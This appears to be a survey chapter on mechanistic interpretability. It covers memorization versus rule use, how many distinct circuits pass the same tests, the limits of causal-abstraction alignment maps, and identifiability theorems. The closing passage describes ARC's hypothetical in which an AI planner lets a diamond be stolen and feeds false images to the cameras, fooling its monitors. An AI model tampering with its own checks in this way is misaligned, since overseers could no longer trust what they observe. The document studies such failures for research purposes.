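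Chess allows more control, because researchers can choose positions by how much relevant material the training data is likely to contain. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), models that answered without step-by-step reasoning fell to the level of random play in positions with little precedent. Reasoning helped, but less per token in such positions. A model's ability to go beyond recall may therefore depend on how much computation it does before answering, as well as on its weights.

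White-box studies look inside the model for the difference between memorizing and generalizing. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) splits weight matrices into components according to how sharply the loss curves along them. Removing components with low curvature made models recite less training text. It also damaged arithmetic and factual recall, but affected logical reasoning less. Arithmetic seems to share weights with recitation in those models. This may mean that the models look up sums, or only that both tasks need precision.

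Hong and colleagues argued in 2025 that a single direction in a model's activations controls the balance between reasoning and memorization. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate reasoning questions from factual recall questions. But that direction may track the type of question rather than how the model answers it. For example, a model might recall the answer to a familiar logic puzzle while its activations still mark the puzzle as a reasoning question.

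### Pairs that remain

In most of these cases, a better-chosen test or an inspection of the weights distinguished networks that ordinary tests had not. Some pairs are harder to distinguish, such as a network that follows a rule everywhere and one that departs from it on a handful of stored inputs. If there are 10⁹⁴ possible inputs, no feasible amount of random testing will find those few. Inspecting the weights might reveal them, but no known method does so reliably for a large model.

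Other pairs are indistinguishable only to outsiders, who often can't check whether a commercial model's training data contained the answer to a question. The developer has the data and may just not have tested the pair yet.

Mixed networks both memorize and apply rules. People do the same when they add long numbers on paper, recalling the sums of single digits from memory and applying a rule for carrying. "They use a table" and "they use a rule" are both true of them, so no experiment needs to choose between the two descriptions. The same applies to the networks with false labels, where the useful questions are how many exceptions a network has stored and on which inputs it uses them. Researchers can partly answer both questions for small networks trained on arithmetic, because they planted the exceptions and know the rule. Nobody has a complete list of the exceptions or the rules for a large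 language model.

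## Several circuits for one behaviour

To explain a behaviour of a network, researchers usually look for the circuit that produces it. For several well-studied behaviours, they have found many circuits in the same network that pass the same tests but share few connections.

### How researchers find and check a circuit

In a transformer, the attention heads and the MLP blocks (which process each position in the text separately) add their outputs to a running total, and later components read from that total. Researchers draw this as a graph in which the nodes are components and an edge means that one component can read another's output. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks and, by one common count, 32,491 edges.

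Much of the research uses a task called indirect object identification. After text such as "Mary and John sat down, and John handed a book to", the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". A circuit for this task is a small set of edges that is enough to produce this result.

Researchers test whether an edge matters by ablating it, which means replacing the signal it carries. Zero ablation replaces the signal with zeros, mean ablation with an average, and resample ablation with the signal from a different input. Resample ablation is a form of patching, which takes three runs. The researcher records the activations on the original text, then on a corrupted text that lacks the relevant information, and then repeats one of these runs with a single activation taken from the other. The component is necessary if its corrupted activation disrupts the behaviour in the original run,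 and sufficient if its original activation restores the behaviour in the corrupted run.

ACDC, a widely used automatic method, works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose ablation changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges are the circuit. Researchers then compare the circuit with the full network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, use this measure:

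circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the network give the same answer)

Researchers call a circuit perfect if its error is zero. Many also delete the circuit and run the rest of the network to check that the behaviour disappears, and they prefer circuits with fewer edges. None of these criteria guarantees that only one circuit will pass.

### Every circuit in a small network

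Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One, with two hidden layers of three units each, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. They ran every possible circuit in this network with all other units and connections deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

They then interpreted each circuit by labelling its units as logic gates. A label divides a unit's activations into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The unit is an OR gate if the dividing line is at 0.25 and an AND gate if it is at 0.75. Each unit's label must also follow from the labels of the units feeding it. Even with this requirement, the circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

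Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be "A or B, but not both", or "A without B, or B without A", and Méloux and colleagues counted 56 such formulas that were shallow enough for the network. An alignment map specifies which activations represent each intermediate step, such as "A or B". To test a map, they copied those activations from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. They searched for only two of the algorithms and found 159 maps with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. (If the maps can be arbitrarily complicated, a theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network.)

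As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignment maps rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search skipped any circuit that kept 70 percent or more of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one alignment map.

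Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the decrease was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. This suggests that the problem arises partly because XOR is so simple. Apart from some random noise, it has only four possible inputs, so a circuit needs to get only four answers right.

Méloux and colleagues found the same problem with a harder task. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. The researchers suggest that having many explanations may be acceptable if each one helps to predict or control the network.

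### Many circuits in language models

Exhaustive search is infeasible for a language model. GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges form about 10⁹⁷⁸¹ subsets, so researchers can find further circuits for a behaviour but can't rule them out this way.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify the indirect object, with a penalty for reusing edges from a circuit they had already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, 4.1 percent of the edges in the two combined. After 20 searches, only 11 of the 7,382 edges that belonged to at least one circuit belonged to all of them. The penalty wasn't the main reason for the small overlap, because the circuits from 20 searches without it shared only 20 of 6,560 edges.

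Different circuits may implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. In their copying task, the text contains five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. Four conditions each used words from a single frequency band, based on how common the words were in Pythia's training data, and a fifth drew on all four bands. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of texts for each condition and model, which produced 75 circuits.

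The circuits differed considerably even within a band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 percent of their edges on average, compared with 36.6 percent for two circuits from different bands. This gap is small but statistically reliable, and could mean that the model copies rare words by a special mechanism. If so, edges that ACDC selected only for rare words should help mainly with copying rare words.

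To test this, the researchers started with the edges selected in all five conditions and added those selected in only one. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition they came from and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97 percent as much. Across the five models, this ratio ranged from 81 to 97 percent. In the four larger models, the edges selected in at least three conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

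Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the activations at the end of one text with those from a text in another band. The same four models then produced the other text's target at least 94 percent of the time. Swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band.

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers either to copy an answer from the text or to recall it from a memorized table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablation had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those six, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The researchers repeated the main analysis on a grammar task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, and found ratios of 94 to 99 percent.

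This is good evidence that Pythia doesn't have separate copying mechanisms for rare and common words, but it doesn't show that Pythia has only one. A model could have two and use both for every word, and the circuits would still transfer from one frequency band to another.

### Separate groups of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of small groups of neurons (single units in the MLP blocks). This was feasible because each group had only 12 neurons, and therefore 4,096 subsets. The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and the questions required two steps. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character in *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then answer "Scar".

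Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and set their activations to the values they had when the model was asked only for the main character. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", to the correct one. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect. Changing the preference rarely required all 12 chosen neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest sufficient groups had four, eight and seven neurons in the three models. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the preference.

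Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the intermediate one. Separate groups existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing results from one model, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

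Arithmetic could explain this. If neurons' effects add up and 12 neurons together lower the margin by 5, they may contain two separate groups that can each overcome a margin of 2, but not two that can each overcome a margin of 3. The number of alternatives would then depend on how close the model was to changing its answer, as well as on how its mechanism is organized.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how transfer tests can mislead. In Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for reworded and new questions. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's performance depended on these activations,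 but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

The edges in Pythia that helped with both rare and common words could also carry a general signal that many mechanisms need. Consistent with this, many of them came from heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. The activation swaps are better evidence of a shared mechanism, because they changed which word the model produced.

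### Analysts' choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 small for circuits that identify the indirect object, keeping the model and task fixed while varying the analyst's choices. Mahale combined published options for scoring edges, ablating them, corrupting the text, measuring performance and setting the size threshold, along with two styles of prompt and five random seeds. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. For the rest, no circuit met the threshold.

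A fixed program then described each circuit by its size and whether it lay mostly in the early, middle or late layers. Two combinations chosen at random led to different descriptions 73.2 percent of the time. The most common description was of a widely distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1 percent), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5 percent).

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and a circuit of 10 edges can't have more than 0.1 percent overlap with one of 10,000. These differences also lower the median overlap between circuits, which was 4 percent. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, 27.1 percent of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2 percent for random sets of edges. So the search methods do find something about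 the model, but what they find still depends on the analyst.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable by checking whether they got the same examples right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 percent of examples on average, but some agreement is expected by chance. For example, two circuits that are each right 95 percent of the time will agree on 90.5 percent of examples even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 if agreement is no higher than chance, given the circuits' accuracy, and 1 if the circuits always agree. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not different samples of a single mechanism, contrary to what Bayat Makou and colleagues found for Pythia.

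The low kappa is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems. Mahale's least accurate circuits were right only 51 percent of the time, and two circuits that are close to guessing will have a kappa near zero whatever mechanism the model uses. The better circuits are stronger evidence, because their accuracy reached 95 percent and kappa still stayed below 0.05 at every size, so their errors fell on different examples. But those errors may come from what each circuit leaves out rather than from a difference in mechanism.

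The same calculation weakens part of the case for a single mechanism in Pythia. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples, and take this to mean that the circuits don't have systematic differences beyond those visible in average accuracy. But their circuits averaged 88 to 96 percent accuracy, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79 to 92 percent of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The agreement is therefore no evidence of a shared mechanism, and the case for one depends on the transfer tests and the swaps.

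### Redundancy, sampling and weak criteria

Researchers may find several circuits for one behaviour because the network is redundant, because their method samples from a class of equivalent answers, or because their criteria are too weak. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same network.

A redundant network has more than one pathway that can produce the same behaviour. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 that became active when they ablated the heads that normally supply the name in the model's output. McGrath and colleagues later described similar compensation in other cases and called it the hydra effect. Redundancy can mislead researchers who ablate one component at a time, since removing either of two sufficient pathways may have no effect. A better test is to remove each pathway separately and then both together.

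Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backups because they are all active when the model runs normally. Their main test doesn't establish this, because it sets almost every edge to zero, and a model in that state is not running normally. Another of their results is evidence that the circuits are not complete spare copies of each other. When they removed the circuit of 1,158 edges from the model, accuracy fell to 46 percent, about chance, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges were essential, or signals from elsewhere in the model interfered.

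Another circuit has just three edges, which form a single path from the input to the output, and it chooses the right name 86.7 percent of the time. Cutting any one of these edges in the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31 percent. Other routes in the model can evidently make up for one cut but not for two.

When a method samples from a class of equivalent answers, the circuits it returns are different subsets of a single mechanism. Suppose a mechanism has ten connections and any seven of them carry enough of the signal. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient circuit could return any of the 120 possible sets of seven. Researchers can detect this by repeating the search. In the largest Pythia model, only 21 to 27 percent of edges appeared in all three searches on the same band, but each circuit worked about equally well on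 the texts from the other searches. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them.

If the criteria are too weak, some of the circuits that pass don't reproduce what the network does, and a more demanding test would exclude them. The usual score for indirect objects only compares two names. The wrong name appears twice in the text and the right one once, so a circuit that just favoured the less frequent name would get a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also ran a different search method with two objectives. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4 percent of their edges when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 34 percent when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

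Bayat Makou and colleagues found another weakness in how researchers check circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. For the connections common to all five conditions, this practice raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections.

They conclude that their results directly support sampling, and are compatible with redundancy but don't establish it. To establish redundancy, someone would have to ablate several circuits in a targeted way. Anyone with the weights of a small model could do this, so many of these descriptions are rivals that nobody has yet tested properly. Some aren't rivals, because two circuits can each be sufficient for the behaviour. Such descriptions conflict only if each circuit is supposed to be the one the model uses.

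### The dispute over group multiplication

Three teams disagreed about a small network even though they had all its weights and could test every input. The network has one hidden layer. It receives two of the 120 permutations, or reorderings, of five objects and must output their product, which is the permutation that results from applying one after the other. Mathematicians call the set of 120 permutations with this multiplication a group.

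Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Each permutation can be represented by a 4-by-4 matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. To score c as a possible answer for the product ab, the network would add up the diagonal entries of the matrix for abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. This sum is largest when c is correct, because abc⁻¹ then leaves everything in place. The method Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

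Scores of this kind, from the 4-by-4 matrices and a simpler set that records only whether a permutation is odd or even, accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the rest didn't increase the loss.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron's input was almost constant within certain sets of permutations, called cosets. One coset contains all the permutations that move object 1 to position 5. A neuron for this coset receives zero total input when the product belongs to it, so if the neuron is active, the product is not in the coset. There are 25 cosets of this form, and together they identify every permutation.

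Stander and colleagues tested their account by replacing the network's ReLU with the absolute value. A ReLU neuron doesn't respond to negative input, so on their account it misses some of the products it should rule out. The absolute value should correct this, and the loss did fall. They also argued that cosets could explain most of the evidence for matrix multiplication. They found no sign that the hidden layer multiplied matrices, except in the odd-or-even case, where the matrices are single numbers.

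Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The 4-by-4 matrices act on five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and multiplying by any of them merely reorders the points. The neurons' weights are built from these points. The weights therefore follow the pattern of the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. They are also constant on cosets, because all the permutations that move a point to the same place give the same value. According to Wu and colleagues, the network's score for an answer z to the product of x and y is approximately a sum of terms like this:

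score(z) = −Σ (b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′) × ReLU(a · (b − b′))

Here b and b′ run over all 25 pairs of points, ρ(g) is the matrix for the permutation g, and a is a fixed vector the network has learned. If z is correct, the matrix leaves b′ where it is. The first factor is then largest when b = b′, where the second factor is zero, so the largest penalties disappear. If z is wrong, the matrix can move b′ onto a different point b, and the penalty remains.

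This account also explains why networks learn another set of 4-by-4 matrices much less often, even though those matrices would work as well. The smallest set of points for those matrices has ten members instead of five, so they need 100 neurons instead of 25.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that take a network's weights and an explanation and return a proven lower bound on the network's accuracy. Trying all 14,400 inputs gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. With a good explanation, a program can construct an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, check it on a single input, which is enough because the idealized network is symmetric, and calculate how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. Where the explanation leaves something open, the program has to use the worst case.

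Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Using their own explanation, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. Using the coset explanation, the guaranteed accuracy was 0 percent for all 100. This is not strong evidence against the coset explanation, since they acknowledge that their program for it may have produced needlessly low guarantees.

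The alterations by Stander and colleagues turned out to be weak evidence for cosets, because Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not have been using the coset method as described and got results that pointed in the same direction. A result that one explanation predicts may also fit others, though an alteration can still refute an explanation by producing a result that contradicts it.

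Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. In many of the others, they found specific departures from their account, such as missing pairs of points or a vector *a* that changed from pair to pair. Those networks still had both features the earlier teams had described, so having both doesn't determine how a network computes its answer.

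## Assumptions that make an internal description unique

The three teams that studied group multiplication disagreed about which algorithm the network used. Causal abstraction defines "used" formally. A network uses an algorithm if changing one of the algorithm's intermediate values has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. Without limits on what counts as a match, almost any network meets this definition for almost any algorithm.

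### Matching an algorithm to a network

In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. For example, the answer is yes for AABB and ABCD, and no for AABC. A natural algorithm calculates L (whether the first two objects are the same) and R (whether the last two are), then answers yes if L equals R.

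To test this algorithm, a researcher uses an interchange intervention, the same kind of swap between two runs that Méloux and colleagues used for XOR. On the base input AABC, L is true, R is false and the answer is no. On the source input DEFF, L is false. If the algorithm processes AABC with the value of L from DEFF, L and R are both false and the answer becomes yes. The researcher copies the activations thought to carry L from the network's run on DEFF into its run on AABC. If those activations carry L, the network's answer should also change to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

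Networks rarely store a value like L in dedicated units, so the alignment map translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these and translates the result back. The usual method, distributed alignment search, finds the map by gradient descent, adjusting it to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on the equality task in which no set of individual units matched L and R, but a rotation of the activations revealed both.

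### Why an unrestricted map matches everything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
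- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

The proof in effect hides a look-up table in the map. No two inputs share the same activations, so a layer's activations identify the input. The map can then give each input a unique number in every coordinate, because there are countably many inputs and uncountably many real numbers. Each coordinate alone then identifies the input, so it determines L, R or any other intermediate value, whether or not the network computes that value.

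Swapping a coordinate usually creates a combination that no input produces. The map's designer can choose which activations this combination translates back into, and picks ones that make the network give the predicted answer. For the swap from DEFF into AABC, any unused activations that lead to a yes would work, so the later layers never have to compare L with R.

Such a map may exist even if no one can build it. There are 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, so the table would have to cover about 10¹⁸⁸ pairs. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether ordinary training could find reversible neural networks that work as maps.

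They began with a small network trained on the equality task. With rotations, accuracy for the algorithm that uses L and R fell substantially in the third layer, which a researcher might take to mean that the network had already combined the two values. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 percent even in networks with random weights. But no map exceeded about 50 percent for an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

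They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on identifying the indirect object. The algorithm had one intermediate value, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. At every size, models with random weights reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy. Those models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this result, and the map must have done most of the computation.

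As training progressed, simpler maps could produce a good match. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but a map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. How simple a map can be may therefore be more informative than whether one exists. However, nobody has a principled rule for how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

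Sutter and colleagues also tested maps on names absent from the maps' training data, and accuracy was low. A map that matched how the model represents the order of the two people should have worked for any names.

### Rocks that compute

Philosophers had a similar dispute about physical systems. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) summarises Hilary Putnam's 1988 claim that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules. Suppose a rock passes through the physical states p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, and the machine goes through the states A, B, A, B. If "A" means "p₁ or p₃" and "B" means "p₂ or p₄", the rock has implemented the machine.

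It may not be enough to require that the rock would also do the right thing if it had started in another state or received another input. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the argument that someone who can define states arbitrarily can match those hypothetical cases too. David Chalmers proposed a stricter condition, under which the machine's state has several components, each component corresponds to its own part of the physical system, and the parts affect one another as the components do.

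Geiger and colleagues see the theorem about alignment maps as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. Interchange interventions already test hypothetical cases, and each of the algorithm's variables has its own coordinates. But if the researcher can choose any coordinates, almost anything can count as a "part", so Chalmers's condition excludes very little.

They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map matches, but deny that every such match is explanatory. A good explanation should also predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. For example, if a child solves the equality task by working out L and R for shapes and faces, the same algorithm should work for arrows once the child can tell up from down. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used variables found with linear maps to predict how language models would handle changed versions of a task,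 such as prices in another currency. By this standard, the failure on new names counts heavily against the non-linear maps. The standard still doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, because different algorithms can make the same predictions for new inputs.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Most researchers restrict alignment maps to rotations or other linear maps. They justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of activation space, such as lines or planes. For instance, moving the activations along one direction might change a sentence's subject from singular to plural. A linear map can't contain an arbitrary look-up table, so the proof no longer applies.

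Geiger and colleagues list successful uses of linear maps for arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment and grammar. Those studies assumed linearity, so they show that many variables have a linear representation but not that all do. The Pythia experiments provide a different kind of support, since the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formalize the intuition.

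The clearest counterexample to linearity comes from Csordás and colleagues, who found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence encode a symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. Evidence from language models is harder to classify. These models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, which Sutter and colleagues count as evidence against linearity. Geiger and colleagues maintain that nobody has found a non-linear causal variable in a large pretrained language model. The disagreement is partly about definitions. A circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, but the angle that identifies the day is not a linear function of the coordinates.

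### The interpretability illusion

Linear maps can also give misleading results. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged. For an input x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is zero on every input, so the third determines the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in values from a run on 5. Copying the third unit changes the output to 5. But copying the position along the diagonal between the first two units changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the first unit differs between the two inputs, so copying the diagonal position also changes the second unit, which affects the output.

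Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction that records which of two people a sentence names first. Copying the activation along a direction they found in an MLP block reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent, although copying all of the block's activations slightly increased that preference. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the block's activation space have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the direction's component in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent. A direction in the running total that components read from was more convincing, because it reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, enough to reverse it on average, and still reduced it by 127.5 percent after a similar removal.

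They concluded that manipulating a model and identifying what it normally uses are different aims, and that success at the first can create an illusion of success at the second. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published a reply. As *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the reply argued that a genuine representation can overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so an explanation isn't wrong just because it uses such directions.

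The three-unit network partly supports this reply. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer would make the suspicious direction the one that carries the signal, so the distinction between the two directions is artificial in that case. But in their real examples, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components of the model.

Both sides could accept all of these measurements. Any direction that reliably has the intended effect is enough to control the model, but explaining how the model ordinarily chooses a name requires finding the direction it uses to do so. The result for the whole MLP block is evidence that the block doesn't supply that direction.

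*Parasite Features* extends the problem to directions that are active in normal use. A linear map can combine a direction that separates inputs by one property with an unrelated direction that changes the output. The paper tests this with the nonsensical rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". Using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, it finds a variable that appears to implement this rule in a Pythia model.

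They found a more plausible but probably spurious variable in Llama-3.1-8B. It was meant to represent carrying a one in two-digit addition, and it changed the tens digit as predicted. But deleting the two dimensions involved reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, and the same kind of map could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10. This is strong evidence that the variable was spurious, but not proof, because the model could have compensated for the deletion. They also proved that maps of this kind exist whenever the inputs form sufficiently separate clusters, and that a rotation is enough under stricter conditions.

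### What outputs determine about representations

Identifiability theorems approach uniqueness from the outputs. In its last step, a language model multiplies its representation of the text, f(x), by a vector g(y) for each possible next token y. The results are scores called logits, which it converts into probabilities. For any two tokens y and y₀,

log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

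If two models assign the same probabilities to every token after every text, the log-ratio of any two tokens' probabilities is also the same for both. Suppose the models represent a text x as M-dimensional vectors f(x) and f′(x). Choosing M tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent gives M linear equations, whose solution is f(x) = A f′(x), with the same matrix A for every text. Roeder and colleagues published a version of this theorem in 2021. It requires diversity, meaning that both the text representations and the differences between token vectors span all M dimensions.

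The theorem therefore determines the last representation up to an invertible linear map. If a linear rule recovers a concept from one model's representation, another linear rule recovers it from the other's. The angles between concepts can differ, because A may stretch some directions more than others. The theorem does not constrain the earlier layers, so the two models can compute the same final representation with different circuits.

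Outputs can sometimes determine weights as well. The function 3 × ReLU(2x − 4) is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. Precise queries can find the bend and the slope, but 1 × ReLU(6x − 12) has the same graph. In a network with one hidden layer, each active unit creates such a bend. If the bends are all in different places, they determine the weights except for the order and scaling of the units and, sometimes, which side of its bend each unit is active on. A unit that never switches on doesn't affect the outputs, and two bends very close together look like one.

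The theorem about representations requires the two models' outputs to be exactly equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their representations. Suppose a model's representations form clusters around a circle, one for each next word, and a second model has the same clusters in a different order, so different words are neighbours. If both models are very confident, each gives almost all the probability to the correct word, and the order affects only the tiny probabilities of the other words. Making the word vectors longer brings the divergence as close to zero as one likes without moving the clusters. The paper also reports very different representations in trained image classifiers that performed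 similarly well.

A different measure of closeness restores the guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that if the average squared difference between two models' logits is small enough, their representations are nearly related by a linear map. A small divergence ensures this only weakly. If no token has a probability below τ, then

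squared logit distance ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000 and the factor in brackets is at least 23 million, so a divergence of one in a million would allow a squared distance of about 23. By the bound given earlier, reliably telling those models apart from sampled tokens would take at least 1.6 million samples, but someone who can see the logits can measure the difference directly.

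This matters in practice for distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained to minimise the divergence could match their teacher's predictions but lose concepts that a linear rule could read from the teacher. Students trained to match the logits preserved those concepts better.

### Which assumptions can be tested

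All these routes to a unique description depend on assumptions, of which diversity is among the easiest to test. Anyone with the weights can calculate whether the token vectors span the space, and can confirm the rest of the diversity condition by finding enough texts with linearly independent representations. Sampling cannot prove that different inputs always produce different activations, although finding two inputs with the same activations would disprove it. Sampling can also disprove, but not prove, that two models' outputs are exactly equal, and the outputs of separately trained models almost never are.

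Linearity is harder to test, because the search for a variable already assumes some class of maps. If a non-linear map scores higher than a linear one, the network may store the variable non-linearly, or the map may be computing the variable itself. To help tell these apart, researchers can fit the same class of maps to a network with random weights. If the maps succeed there, their success on the trained network is weak evidence that it stores the variable. Researchers can also test the map on names or numbers absent from its training data.

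Researchers can test a particular variable by deleting it and seeing whether performance suffers. They can also check whether swapped activations resemble natural ones, since *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that interventions can produce unnatural activations. Parasite features can pass this second check because the model may produce the swapped activations for other inputs.

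No experiment on a network can determine whether an explanation should serve control or attribution, or how much accuracy is worth giving up for a simpler map. Researchers have to make these choices, and readers can judge them only if they know what was chosen. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would identify a mechanism. They recommend that authors list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

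## Mechanisms that no efficient procedure can tell apart

Even if researchers agreed on what counts as a mechanism, they might be unable to tell which one produced a particular output. Paul Christiano raised this possibility in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022). He asked whether, when a network can produce the same output in two clearly different ways, there is always an efficient procedure that takes an input and returns which way the network used. The examiner has the weights and can record every activation, so the only obstacle is the amount of computation.

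### The diamond and the cameras

ARC's usual example is a diamond in a vault, watched by several cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show after any proposed series of actions, and a planner searches for actions that should leave the diamond on camera. One plan locks the vault, while another lets a thief take the diamond and feeds the cameras false images. The model predicts the same images for both plans, so if tampering is easier than guarding, the planner may well choose tampering. Better cameras might only postpone the problem. Christiano warns that a system might work well for a long time and then fail abruptly and catastrophically.

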